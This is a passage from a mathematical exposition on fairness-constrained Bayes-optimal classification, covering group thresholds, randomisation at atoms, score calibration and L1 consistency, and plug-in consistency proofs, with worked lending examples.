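because f* is 1 wherever the second factor is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Averaging over everyone, the φ₁ terms cancel, since both rules meet the same constraint. That leaves E[f* · φ₀] ≥ E[f · φ₀]. If the constraint is an upper limit instead of an equality, the argument also needs c to be at least 0.

Setting φ₀ = 2η − 1 and φ₁ = w recovers f_t, with t in the role of c. The lemma also gives uniqueness: if nobody falls exactly on a threshold, every other optimal rule agrees with f* except on a zero fraction of people. But it doesn't show that a suitable c exists. In the duality argument, the multiplier is the point where g peaks. Zeng and colleagues instead show directly that D(f_t) is continuous and never increases with t, assuming that η and w have probability densities within each group, which excludes atoms.

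The lemma extends to several constraints, so it also applies to equalised odds, with a multiplier t₁ on the true positive gap and t₂ on the false positive gap. Both weights are linear in η, so each group should again have a single threshold. Zeng and colleagues state a theorem to that effect for every positive tolerance, but it can't hold when the tolerance is small. If t₁ = q₁ and t₂ = −r₁, the bracket for group 1 is

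2η − 1 − η + (1 − η) = 0

for every member of the group. Everyone in group 1 is tied, even though η has no atoms, and the constraints alone determine how the rule treats them. Meeting the constraints can then take randomisation. In the worked example with a tolerance of 0.01, any pair of thresholds that qualifies must approve roughly four fifths or more of each group, or almost nobody, and the lowest error is about 39%. A rule that randomises in group 1 achieves exact equalised odds with an error of 29.3%. This agrees with the two-threshold rule of Hardt and colleagues.

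### Atoms, and when randomisation is necessary

The example of the lender with 200 applicants shows what goes wrong in the duality proof when η has atoms. While t is below 0.1, group 0's threshold is above 0.4 and the approval gap stays at 0.35. Once t passes 0.1, the threshold drops below 0.4, the rule approves everyone in group 0, and the gap jumps to −0.40. No value of t gives a gap of zero, so the function g has a kink at 0.1 instead of a flat peak.

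g is still highest at the kink, where it gives a lower bound of 35% on the error. At t = 0.1, the 75 group 0 applicants at 0.4 are at the threshold, so L has the same value whatever the rule decides about them. The fair rule that approves 7/15 of them therefore meets the bound. If the rule has to treat all 75 alike, its error is at least 43%, which leaves a duality gap of 8 percentage points.

A tie in η doesn't always require randomisation. If the applicants at 0.4 differ in something irrelevant to repayment, such as when they applied, the lender could approve the earliest 7/15 of them and reach the same error with a deterministic rule. The generalised lemma allows this because the approval probability on the threshold can depend on x in any way. Randomisation is unavoidable when the tied applicants have identical files, or when the post-processor has access only to the score and the group.

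*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022), which their 2024 paper largely supersedes, derived the demographic parity rule without any assumption about atoms. The thresholds are the same, and each group has its own approval probability for people exactly on its threshold. If η has a density in each group, these probabilities don't matter.

The probability of 7/10 in Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's population with three types of people can be worked out by hand. Let the feature x be −1, 0 or 1:

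| x | Share of population | η | Share in the sensitive group | Best fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | All | Approve with probability 7/10 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1 | None | Approve |

The sensitive group is 7/12 of the population, with 1/4 at x = −1 and 1/3 at x = 0. The other group is 5/12, with 1/4 at x = −1 and 1/6 at x = 1. Approving everyone at x = 1 gives the other group an approval rate of (1/6)/(5/12), or 2/5. If the rule approves people at x = 0 with probability π, the sensitive group's rate is π·(1/3)/(7/12), or 4π/7. The two rates match when π = 7/10. The error is then 1/6, the same as without the fairness constraint.

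Even if it can use group membership, a deterministic rule must approve none, 3/7, 4/7 or all of the sensitive group, and none, 2/5, 3/5 or all of the other group. The approval rates are therefore equal only if it approves everyone or nobody. Approving nobody is better, with an error of 1/3, twice that of the randomised rule.

The value 7/10, from Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), corrects the 1/2 given in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, where the example first appeared in 2020. With 1/2, the approval rate would be 2/7 for the sensitive group and 2/5 for the other, a gap of about 0.11. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic also give 12/70 as the tolerance at which a deterministic rule becomes good enough. This is 4/7 − 2/5, the gap if the rule approves everyone at x = 0.

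The example also exposes a flaw in the 2022 theorem of Zeng and colleagues. According to the theorem, if the largest value of D(f) among all ordinary Bayes classifiers is within the tolerance, any Bayes classifier is optimal under the fairness rule. Here the largest value is 12/70, or about 0.17, so the condition holds at a tolerance of 0.2. But refusing everyone at x = 0 is also a Bayes classifier, and it leaves a gap of 0.4 in the other direction, which exceeds the tolerance. The choice between Bayes classifiers matters when a positive fraction of people have η of exactly 1/2.

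### A theorem for general constraints

The same 2020 paper, *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin, contains a more general result. Its Theorem 1 divides the population into groups X₁ to X_K and puts one constraint on each:

E[w_k(x) · f(x) | x in X_k] = b_k

The weights w_k and the targets b_k can be anything, as long as approving everybody with some probability c, strictly between 0 and 1, meets all the constraints. By the theorem, the best rule then has a threshold t_k for each group. It approves people in X_k with η above t_k, refuses those with η below it, and approves those exactly at t_k with some fixed probability. The theorem needs no assumption about atoms, whereas the earlier theorem of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, which also gave group thresholds, assumed that η has a positive density on the unit interval.

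The condition on c ensures that the duality gap is zero. It is a case of Slater's condition from convex optimisation, which requires at least one solution that meets the constraints with values strictly between 0 and 1. Fairness constraints always satisfy the condition, as Alabdulmohsin and Lucic point out, because a rule that ignores everything about a person treats all groups alike. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Quotas of 30% for one group and 50% for another violate it, since no single c meets both, yet the best rule still approves the top 30% of one group and the top 50% of the other, ranked by η.

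The proof adds a small penalty, (γ/2)·E[f²], to the error. With the penalty, the approval probability climbs gradually from 0 to 1 over a band of scores, and this ramp is also the basis of the unconstrained-optimisation algorithms. Letting γ go to 0 shrinks the band to a single point, and the rule becomes

approve if 2η(x) − 1 > μ · w(x)

where μ is the group's multiplier. The threshold for η is therefore 1/2 + μ·w(x)/2, which varies with the weight as well as the group. The theorem's wording promises a single threshold for each X_k, and that follows only in special cases, such as when the weight is constant within X_k or is a linear function of η.

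The difference matters under the paper's own definition of fairness, which allows X₁ to be the whole population, with parity between two sensitive groups as the constraint. Read literally, the theorem then gives everyone the same threshold. In the worked example, any common threshold strictly between 0 and 1 approves a larger share of group 1 than of group 0, so a common threshold is fair only if it approves everyone or refuses everyone, and the better of these two options has an error of 45%. The formula in the proof gives the correct thresholds, 5/9 for group 1 and 4/9 for group 0, with an error of 27.2%. The weight is 1/2 for people in group 1 and −1/2 for people in group 0, and the multiplier is 2/9. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic repeat the theorem in 2021 with the same wording. The result is safe to use if each "group" consists of people who share a weight as well as a set X_k.

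## What the input scores must satisfy

The fair Bayes classifier applies its thresholds to η, but a post-processor has only the score s, the trained model's estimate of η. A score can be good in several senses: it gives the right decision at a threshold of 1/2; it ranks people correctly within each group; it is calibrated within groups, meaning that among people of one group with score s, a fraction s have label 1; or its L1 error, the average of |s − η|, goes to 0 as the training sample grows. Only a vanishing L1 error gives a general guarantee of Bayes consistency, and in the limit it implies the other three properties.

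### Accuracy at a threshold of 1/2

The worked example has two equally large groups, with η uniform on [0, 1] in group 1 and on [0, 0.8] in group 0. Under exact demographic parity, the best thresholds are 5/9 for group 1 and 4/9 for group 0, so the rule has to distinguish a group 1 applicant at 0.52 from one at 0.60. Ordinary classification doesn't need to distinguish them, because both are above 1/2. A training method can therefore be Bayes consistent in the usual sense, with its error converging to the Bayes error, and produce scores that cannot be used to set a fair threshold.

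Hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, has this property. Code the label as y = 1 or y = −1 and let the model output a number t. The loss is 1 − y·t when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. For a person with probability η and an output between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

η(1 − t) + (1 − η)(1 + t) = 1 + t(1 − 2η)

This is linear in t, so the best output is 1 if η is above 1/2 and −1 if η is below it. Given enough data, a sufficiently flexible model outputs only the sign of 2η − 1, which doesn't indicate how far η is from 1/2.

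Suppose the lender in the worked example receives such a score. It sees only each applicant's group and whether η is above 1/2, which is true of 50% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0. It can close the gap by approving an extra eighth of group 0, but it must choose them at random from the people below 1/2. Their average η is 1/4, so each approval adds 1/2 an expected mistake. It could instead refuse an eighth of group 1, chosen at random from the people above 1/2. Their average η is 3/4, so each refusal also adds 1/2 an expected mistake. Any mixture of the two that closes the gap adds the same error. The two groups' error rates rise by a total of 1/16, so the overall error rises by 1/32, from 0.2688 to 0.3000.

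With the true η, parity raises the error rate by 1/288, a ninth of the increase with the hinge-loss output. Both corrections change the same number of decisions, but the lender who knows η changes them for people whose η is near 1/2, so each change adds only 1/18 of a mistake on average. More data doesn't close this gap, because it brings the hinge-loss output closer to the sign of 2η − 1, not to η.

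The example matters for reading the theorems on unconstrained optimisation. In *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, Alabdulmohsin writes that the algorithm is Bayes consistent if the original classifier is "itself Bayes consistent". In the usual sense of the phrase, the hinge-loss classifier qualifies, and the claim would be false. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic spell out what they mean in their 2021 version. They rescale the score to f = 2s − 1 and require

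E|2η − 1 − f| → 0

which is L1 convergence. For the limiting hinge-loss output, this quantity is 0.54 in the worked example, twice the Bayes error, and it stays there at any sample size.

### Correct ranking

If the score is a strictly increasing function of η within each group, every threshold on η corresponds to a threshold on the score. The fair Bayes classifier can then still be written as a group threshold rule on the score, but the lender has to find the thresholds.

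Suppose the model outputs s = η², which ranks everyone correctly but underestimates η. If the lender treats s as η and applies the thresholds 1/2 + t and 1/2 − t, it reaches exact parity at t ≈ 0.11. These thresholds correspond to 0.78 and 0.62 on the true η, so the rule approves 22% of each group instead of 44%. Its error is 31.8%, higher than with the sign alone.

Labelled records can fix this. Under exact demographic parity, the best rule approves the top 4/9 of each group, so the lender can try different common approval rates on labelled data and keep the one with the fewest mistakes. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic tune such a target approval rate, ρ, on a validation set. This explains why they describe the input as a monotone transformation of an estimate of η, even though their theorem assumes more. Once ρ is fixed, their rule depends only on the ranking within each group, provided the tolerance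 is zero and the randomisation band is narrow enough.

A method that sets thresholds without labels has no such remedy. Chzhen and colleagues estimate the true positive rates on unlabelled people by using each person's score in place of the missing label. If the scores are on the wrong scale, the estimated rates can be wrong too.

### Calibration within groups

Calibration makes the scale right on average, and it is enough to make thresholding the best use of the score. Take any rule f(s, a) that uses only score and group. Its error is E[η] + E[f · (1 − 2η)]. Now consider everyone in group a with score s. They all have the same approval probability, and calibration means that their average η is s. Averaging over them gives

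R(f) = E[s] + E[f · (1 − 2s)]

The same step works for disparity. Under demographic parity the weights w don't involve η, and under equal opportunity or equal false positive rates they are linear in η, so s can again replace η. The lender faces the same optimisation problem as in the previous section, with s as the regression function. By the duality proof, one threshold on s per group, with randomisation if the threshold falls on an atom, gives the lowest error at a given tolerance among rules that use only the score and the group. The substitution also lets the lender calculate the error and disparity of any such rule without labels.

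*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* proves a related result for scores that take finitely many values. At a fixed approval rate, the largest share of approvals is correct when people are approved from the highest score down, with approvals made at random at the last score value reached. The proof treats the problem as a fractional knapsack, in which people with higher scores are worth more and everyone takes up the same space.

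However, the rule is optimal only among rules based on the score, and the score may contain very little information. A score equal to each group's base rate, like the one the lender bought earlier, is calibrated within groups. But in the worked example, the best rule based on that score under exact parity refuses everyone and has an error of 45%.

Calibration and accuracy together are still not enough. If the lender recalibrated the hinge-loss output by replacing each value with the average η of the people who share it, group 1 would have scores of 0.75 and 0.25, and group 0 would have scores of 0.65 and 0.25. This score is calibrated within groups and gives the right decision at 1/2, but its parity error is still 30% because recalibration doesn't restore the differences between people on the same side of 1/2.

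Calibration and strictly correct ranking together make the L1 error 0. If s is a strictly increasing function of η within a group, everyone in the group with the same s also has the same η. Calibration then implies that this η equals s.

| Score in the worked example | Right at 1/2 | Ranks correctly within groups | Calibrated within groups | L1 error | Error under exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
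| η itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 27.2% |
| 1 if η > 1/2, otherwise 0 | Yes | Many ties | No | 0.269 | 30.0% |
| The same, recalibrated | Yes | Many ties | Yes | 0.116 | 30.0% |
| η² | No | Yes | No | 0.177 | 31.8%, or 27.2% with a tuned approval rate |
| The group's base rate | No | All tied | Yes | 0.225 | 45.0% |

### What a small L1 error guarantees

Under demographic parity, a group-aware rule's disparity doesn't depend on η, so a bad score can only affect the error. Write R_s(f) for the error the lender would calculate by treating s as η. It differs from the true error by

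R(f) − R_s(f) = E[(η − s)(1 − 2f)]

Since 1 − 2f lies between −1 and 1, the lender misjudges any rule's error by at most ε, the L1 error of the score. The rule that looks best to the lender therefore has a true error at most ε above its calculated error. Its calculated error is no higher than the fair Bayes classifier's calculated error, which is at most ε above that classifier's true error. So the true error of the lender's rule is at most 2ε above that of the fair Bayes classifier.

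Xian and colleagues prove this bound with a geometric argument that treats the loss from enforcing parity as the distance each group's scores have to move. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) extends the bound to several fairness criteria, provided that the method measures disparity correctly. By the same argument, L1 convergence is sufficient for ordinary Bayes consistency when there is no fairness constraint, but the hinge-loss example shows that it is not necessary.

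The bound can be loose. The recalibrated hinge-loss score has an L1 error of 0.116, so the bound allows a loss of 23 percentage points, but the actual loss is 2.8 points.

The average error can also be small when the scores for a minority group are inaccurate. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, the scores for its members could be wrong by 0.5 on average while adding only 0.005 to the overall L1 error. Chzhen and colleagues therefore state the requirement for each group separately. The separate requirement makes no difference in the limit as long as each group's share of the population is fixed and positive, but it can matter a lot in a finite sample.

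Under equal opportunity a bad score can also make the rule unfair, because the lender uses the score to calculate true positive rates. For a group-aware rule, the bound of Xian and Zhao implies that the true gap exceeds the tolerance by at most

2 × (L1 error in the group) / (share of the group with label 1)

taking whichever group gives the larger value. An L1 error of 0.02 in a group where 40% would repay could therefore add 0.10 to the gap. Xian and Zhao show that calibration removes this problem. If the score is calibrated within groups, the calculated rates are correct for every rule that uses only score and group, however large the L1 error.

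Chzhen and colleagues add two technical conditions. The average score in each group must not shrink to 0 too quickly, because their estimate of the true positive rate divides by it. Raising every score to at least some small floor meets this condition and increases the L1 error by at most the floor. The estimated score must also have no atoms. Many estimators violate this, including k-nearest neighbours, which averages k labels and so can produce only k + 1 different scores. Adding a small perturbation that shrinks as the sample grows solves the problem. Xian and Zhao add fresh random noise each time the classifier makes a decision. With two classes and uniform noise between −σ and σ, this raises the error by at most σ.

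### Training for L1 convergence

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the standard way to obtain scores that estimate η. The loss for one person is −ln s if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − s) if it is 0. For a person with probability η, the expected loss exceeds its lowest possible value by

η · ln(η/s) + (1 − η) · ln((1 − η)/(1 − s))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities, which is 0 if s = η and positive otherwise. A loss with this property is strictly proper, meaning its unique minimiser is the true probability. Squared error is also strictly proper, but hinge loss is not proper.

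Pinsker's inequality gives the divergence a lower limit of 2(s − η)². Averaging over people, the mean squared error of the score is at most half the excess log loss. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

E|s − η| ≤ √(excess log loss / 2)

with the loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the excess log loss goes to 0, the L1 error does too.

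Because of the square root, the requirement is demanding at any particular sample size. An excess of 0.02 nats guarantees an L1 error of at most 0.1, and so a loss under demographic parity of at most 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one point requires an excess below 0.00005 nats. The lender also can't observe the excess directly, because the lowest possible log loss is unknown. In the worked example it is 0.52 nats, so a model with a log loss of 0.53 is close to the best possible, but the lender can't tell that from the log loss alone.

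The excess has to vanish on the population, not just on the training records, and the model must be able to represent η. A logistic regression that is linear in the features converges to the best model of that form. If η has a different form, some L1 error remains whatever the sample size. Chzhen and colleagues list estimators whose L1 error is known to go to 0 under suitable conditions:

| Estimator | Condition |
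|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood for a Gaussian generative model | Features follow normal distributions given the label |
| Regularised logistic regression | η follows a generalised linear model |
| Local polynomial regression | η is smooth in the Hölder sense |
| k-nearest neighbours | η is Lipschitz, so it changes at most in proportion to the change in features |
| Random forests of several types | Conditions vary with the type |

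The list doesn't include deep neural networks. Xian and Zhao judge nearly optimal scores "not out of reach" in practice now that developers can train large models, but they don't prove this.

A post-processor can also use log loss as its own objective. *Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification* (Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon, 2021) transforms a score into one that satisfies constraints on the groups' average scores, while keeping log loss as low as possible. Its consistency guarantees are for the fair score with the lowest log loss, not the fair classifier with the lowest error. Groups with equal average scores can have different shares of people above 1/2, so thresholding the new score at 1/2 doesn't guarantee demographic parity.

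### When post-processing fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known negative result about post-processing. In its example, half of the population has label 1. Group membership A matches the label with probability 1 − ε, and a single feature X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε. The fairness rule is equalised odds. With ε = 0.05, A is right 95% of the time and X is right 90% of the time. Deciding by X satisfies equalised odds and has an error of 10%.

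A classifier trained only for accuracy outputs A and ignores X, because A is more likely to be right when the two disagree. The post-processor then cannot distinguish members of the same group, so equalised odds forces it to approve both groups at the same rate, and its error is 50%. The same happens with hinge loss.

The true η contains the missing information:

| Group A | Feature X | η | Accuracy-trained output | Best fair decision |
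|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0.679 | 1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.321 | 0 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | Refuse |

A post-processor of η can set group 1's threshold between 0.679 and 0.994 and group 0's between 0.006 and 0.321. The resulting rule decides by X and has the lowest possible error under equalised odds.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's explanation, that the post-processor sees only binary predictions, fits the example above but not the paper's second example, which uses real-valued scores. These scores are trained with squared loss, a strictly proper loss, within a restricted family of models. If the model has to be sparse, the best fit again uses only A, so everyone in a group gets the same score. After correction, the squared loss is 1/4, whereas the best fair model in the family has a loss of at most 0.09 at ε = 0.05.

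Requiring L1 convergence resolves the conflict in both cases, because the L1 error stays above 0 in all of these examples. Accuracy training and hinge loss preserve only the sign of 2η − 1, and the sparse model can't represent η. Woodworth and colleagues accept that correcting the best unrestricted predictor under a strictly convex loss gives an optimal result. They find this unsatisfying because that predictor can't be learned exactly from finite data, and they recommend adding a fairness constraint to training and then applying a post-processing correction on fresh data.

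How often the problem arises in practice is an empirical question. Xian and Zhao cite a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt in which post-processing achieved better trade-offs on real data. They also cite a 2023 proof by Globus-Harris and colleagues that post-processing matches training-time methods over a family of models if the score is multicalibrated, meaning calibrated on many overlapping subsets that the family can pick out. In Xian and Zhao's experiments, training-time methods could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases could not reduce disparities as far as post-processing did.

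### Predictive parity from calibrated scores

Calibration matters more under sufficiency, also called predictive parity, which requires approvals to be correct equally often in every group. The same must hold for refusals. Even thresholding the true η can violate this requirement. In the worked example, a threshold of 1/2 gives a repayment rate of 75% among approved applicants in group 1 and 65% in group 0.

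*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* solves the problem exactly for scores that take finitely many values, using only the score and the group. Let p be the share of approved people with label 1 and q the share of refused people with label 1. For each group, the pairs (p, q) that randomised rules can achieve form a region. A rule satisfies sufficiency if both groups have the same pair, so the fair options are the overlap of the two regions. The fair rule with the lowest error has its pair on the boundary of the overlap, and an algorithm follows that boundary piece by piece, solving a quadratic equation on each. The analysis excludes constant scores as degenerate because they allow only one pair.

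The recalibrated hinge-loss score shows the effect. Half of group 1 scores 0.75 and half scores 0.25, while 37.5% of group 0 scores 0.65 and the rest scores 0.25. The best rule approves everyone at 0.65 or 0.75 and a random quarter of the group 1 applicants at 0.25. This lowers the repayment rate among approved group 1 applicants to 65%. In both groups, 25% of refused applicants would have repaid, and the error is 30%. The rule reaches predictive parity by making extra bad loans in the group that already had the higher approval rate, so the gap in approval rates doubles from 12.5 to 25 percentage points.

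On American credit scores, with non-default as the positive label, the algorithm reduced accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. It equalised the share of approvals that were correct at 91%, up from 79% for black people. For white people, no threshold rule could be optimal, even with randomisation at the cutoff. One optimal rule mixes a threshold with a coin toss that ignores the score.

Real scores are only approximately calibrated. If every score value in each group is within ε of the true share of people with label 1 at that value, the gaps in p and q are each at most 2ε. Because ε is a maximum over score values, a single badly calibrated value can raise it even if few people have that score. In a test on Californian income data, the model's scores were calibrated from training data with 100 bins per group, and the gap in p was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary threshold.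 With only a tenth of the calibration data, the gaps typically stayed below one point. The guarantee covers only the fairness gaps. The distance from the best rule that uses all the features still depends on how much information the score contains.

### Building fairness into the loss

This failure of hinge loss is specific to post-processing. A method that puts the fairness term into the training objective needs only the sign of η minus the fair threshold, which hinge loss can provide. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (November 2026) gives the conditions under which this works. Its objective is an accuracy loss L minus λ times a fairness loss L̄, where λ sets the weight on fairness.

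The conditions concern the slopes of the losses at an output of 0, where the decision changes. Write L₁′ and L₋₁′ for the slopes of the accuracy loss for positive and negative labels, and L̄₁′ and L̄₋₁′ for the slopes of the fairness loss for the two groups. Let α be the cost weight on wrong approvals, which is 1/2 for ordinary error, and let ᾱ be the corresponding weight in the fairness term. Under demographic parity, for convex losses and a group-blind rule, training recovers the best rule for the penalised objective if and only if

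1. L₁′ < L₋₁′
2. L₁′ − L₋₁′ = L̄₁′ − L̄₋₁′
3. αL₁′ + (1 − α)L₋₁′ = λ[ᾱL̄₁′ + (1 − ᾱ)L̄₋₁′]

Conditions 1 and 3 generalise the usual requirements for a surrogate loss. Condition 2 is new and keeps the two losses on the same scale. For example, doubling the fairness loss would make training recover the best rule for a weight of 2λ instead of λ. The conditions are also sufficient for group-aware rules, and there is a separate version for equal opportunity. Logistic, hinge and exponential losses satisfy the conditions when paired with a suitable fairness loss.

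For logistic loss with a linear fairness term, the excess penalised risk is at most √(excess surrogate risk / 2). This bound has the same form as the L1 bound for log loss, and its proof also uses Pinsker's inequality.

The guarantee fails if λ is too large, because the objective then has no minimum. With logistic loss, group-aware rules and equally large groups, η must exceed λ/2 for everyone in group 1. The worked example violates this at every positive λ, since η goes down to 0 in group 1. The fair thresholds of 5/9 and 4/9 correspond to λ = 1/9, and at that value the training objective can fall without limit for applicants with η below 1/18. Exponential loss avoids the problem because it grows fast enough to outweigh the linear fairness term at any λ. In a simulation with logistic loss and 20,000 records, the excess risk stayed small up to the largest allowed λ, about 1.18, and rose steeply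 beyond it.

These results hold for a fixed λ, not for a fixed tolerance, so a lender who wants an approval gap of at most 0.05 has to search for the right λ and retrain the model at each step.

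## Proving consistency for plug-in rules

The fair Bayes classifier depends on quantities that the lender doesn't know: η, the size of each group and the multiplier t. A plug-in rule replaces each with an estimate. To prove that such a rule is Bayes consistent, one has to show that the estimates improve as data accumulate, and that small errors in them cause only a small disparity and a small loss of accuracy. Chzhen and colleagues do this for exact equal opportunity. Their proof is a useful template because it separates errors due to the score from errors due to the thresholds.

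### The algorithm

The lender needs two samples. The labelled sample contains n past borrowers, with their features, groups and labels. The unlabelled sample contains N people with features and groups only, such as recent applicants whose loans are still running. The method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled sample to get a score s(x, a) that estimates η.
2. Score everyone in the unlabelled sample. For each group, add up the scores and divide by N. The result, q̂_a, estimates q_a, the share of the population that is in group a and has label 1.
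3. For each t between −2 and 2, define a candidate rule. It approves people in group 1 if 1 ≤ s · (2 − t/q̂₁), and people in group 0 if 1 ≤ s · (2 + t/q̂₀).
4. Estimate each candidate's true positive rates on the unlabelled sample. A group's rate is the sum of the scores of its approved members, divided by the sum of all its scores. The gap between the two rates is the estimated disparity.
5. Choose the t with the smallest estimated disparity, t̂.

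Chzhen and colleagues write θ for t.

Suppose the unlabelled sample has ten people. Group 1 has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and group 0 has scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.1. The scores add up to 3 and 2, so dividing by ten gives q̂₁ = 0.3 and q̂₀ = 0.2. At t = 0, both thresholds are 1/2, and the estimated true positive rates are 2.3/3, or 77%, in group 1 and 1.3/2, or 65%, in group 0. Raising t lowers group 0's threshold. When t reaches about 0.044, the rule also approves the applicant at 0.45, and group 0's rate jumps to 87.5%. No value of t makes the rates equal, so the method picks one between about 0.044 and 0.1, where the gap is smallest, at 10.8 percentage points. In a larger sample each person accounts for less of the total, so the jumps are smaller.

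### The assumptions

The consistency theorem, Theorem 4.5, has five conditions. The first two concern the population, so the lender can't change them. The other three concern the score.

1. η has no atoms within either group. The best fair rule is then a deterministic threshold rule, like the fitted one.
2. Some people in each group have η of at least 1/2. This keeps the optimal t between −2 and 2, where the method searches.
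3. The L1 error of the score goes to 0 in each group.
4. The average score in each group is at least κ, a positive number that may shrink to 0 as the samples grow, but more slowly than 1/√N. The method divides by the average score, so a value near 0 would magnify other errors.
5. The score has no atoms within either group. Some value of t then balances the groups exactly, apart from sampling error.

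The two samples must also be independent of each other and come from the same population as future applicants. Under these conditions, as both samples grow, the fitted rule's expected disparity goes to 0 and its expected error converges to that of the fair Bayes classifier.

### Why the disparity goes to zero

Write E_a for an average over group a, m_a = E_a[η] for the share of the group with label 1, and ε_a = E_a|s − η| for the L1 error in the group. The proof links three versions of a rule's true positive rate:

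| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| True rate | E_a[η · f] / E_a[η] |
| Score rate | E_a[s · f] / E_a[s] |
| Estimated rate | The score rate, with averages over the unlabelled sample |

The true rate and the score rate differ only because of errors in the score. Let r be the score rate. By definition, E_a[s · (f − r)] = 0, so subtracting this term changes nothing:

true rate − r = E_a[η · (f − r)] / m_a = E_a[(η − s) · (f − r)] / m_a

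Since f − r lies between −1 and 1, the two rates differ by at most ε_a/m_a. Chzhen and colleagues use a longer argument and get a bound twice as large, which makes no difference in the limit.

The score rate and the estimated rate differ because the unlabelled sample is finite. The lender chose the fitted rule using this sample, so the rule might be balanced there only by chance. The proof therefore needs a bound that holds for every cutoff at once. Let D_a be the largest difference, over all cutoffs, between the shares of group a above the cutoff in the population and in the sample. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (1956), D_a shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people sampled from the group, whatever the distribution. With 10,000 people from the group, D_a is below 0.014 with 95% probability.

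The same bound applies to averages weighted by the score, because

E_a[s · 1(s ≥ u)] = ∫₀¹ P_a(s ≥ max(u, v)) dv

where 1(s ≥ u) is 1 if the score is at least u and 0 otherwise, and P_a is the share of group a. Each share inside the integral is within D_a of its sample value, so the whole average is too. The estimated rate divides one such average by another, which puts it within 2D_a/E_a[s] of the score rate. Chzhen and colleagues get the same order of magnitude with tools from empirical process theory. Their constant depends on the groups' shares of the population, since a group that makes up 1% of the sample contributes only N/100 people. They also add two extra people from each group to the sample, so that neither group can be empty.

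It remains to show that the estimated disparity of the fitted rule is small. As t rises, the score rate falls in group 1 and rises in group 0. When t reaches q̂₁, group 1's threshold reaches 1 and the rule approves nobody there. When t falls to −q̂₀, the same happens in group 0. If the score has no atoms, both rates change continuously, so they must be equal at some t in between. At that t, the estimated disparity consists only of sampling error. The method picks the t with the smallest estimated disparity, so its choice can't have a larger one. Adding everything up gives

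Δ(f̂) ≤ ε₁/m₁ + ε₀/m₀ + 4D₁/E₁[s] + 4D₀/E₀[s]

The first two terms vanish as the labelled sample grows, and the last two as the unlabelled sample grows.

### Why the error converges

The proof for the error inserts a rule, f̃, between the fitted rule f̂ and the fair Bayes classifier f*. This intermediate rule uses the estimated score s, but its thresholds come from the true distribution of features and groups, as if the unlabelled sample were infinite. The excess risk then splits into two parts:

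R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R(f̃)] + [R(f̃) − R(f*)]

The difference between f̃ and f* comes from errors in the score. To bound it, the proof uses the function g(t) from the duality argument, which is a lower bound on the error of every fair rule and whose highest value equals R(f*). Let g_s be the same function with s in place of η. If s were the true probability, f̃ would be the fair Bayes classifier. The error that the lender would calculate for f̃ from the scores is therefore the highest value of g_s, which g_s reaches at the multiplier of f̃, called t̃. The true error of f̃ is at most ε higher than this, where ε is the L1 error over the whole population. And R(f*) is at least g(t̃), since no value of g exceeds it. So

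R(f̃) − R(f*) ≤ ε + g_s(t̃) − g(t̃)

Both functions now have the same argument, so they differ only through s and η:

g_s(t̃) − g(t̃) ≤ ε + 2|t̃| · (ε₁/m₁ + ε₀/m₀)

Since t̃ is bounded, the expression goes to 0 as the L1 error does. The proof compares only the values of the two functions and does not show that t̃ converges to the optimal multiplier, so it works even if many multipliers maximize g.

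The bound is useful only in the limit. In the worked example with η uniform on [0, 1] and [0, 0.8], suppose the score is 0.9η, which underestimates everyone's η by 10%. The intermediate rule's error is then only 0.34 percentage points above the fair optimum, while the bound above allows 10.8 points and the published version, with looser constants, allows 98.

The difference between f̂ and f̃ comes mainly from the finite unlabelled sample. The argument is the same, with ĝ_s, the version of g_s computed on the sample, in the place of g_s. At t̂, the fitted rule minimises the sample version of error plus t times disparity. The error that the lender calculates for it on the sample is therefore at most ĝ_s(t̂) plus |t̂| times the estimated disparity. With enough data ĝ_s(t̂) is close to g_s(t̂), which is at most g_s(t̃), the calculated error of f̃. Since |t̂| is at most 2,

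R(f̂) − R(f̃) ≤ 2ε + 2 · (estimated disparity) + (sampling error)

The proof has already shown that the estimated disparity goes to 0. The sampling error includes the largest difference between ĝ_s and g_s over all t between −2 and 2. These functions contain the term t·s/E_a[s], which can be as large as 2/κ, so the sampling error is of order 1/(κ√N). This is why the fourth assumption requires κ to shrink more slowly than 1/√N.

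To bound the sampling error, the published proof by Chzhen and colleagues incorrectly replaces t·s/E_a[s] with a constant, although this quantity varies from person to person. The conclusion still holds because, within each group, the term to be averaged is a monotone function of the score with a range of at most 1 + 2/κ, so its sample average is within (1 + 2/κ) · D_a of its true average.

### Ties in the score and ties in η

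Without the fifth assumption, the disparity may never go to 0. This happens in the lender's population of 200 even with perfect scores. Everyone scores 0.8 or 0.4, so both values are atoms. Under equal opportunity, the ordinary threshold of 1/2 gives true positive rates of 75% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. As t passes 0.125, group 0's threshold drops to 0.4 and its rate jumps from 40% to 100%. The smallest gap any t can achieve is 25 percentage points, with group 0 ahead. The method picks that rule, which has an error of 39%, and more data doesn't change this.

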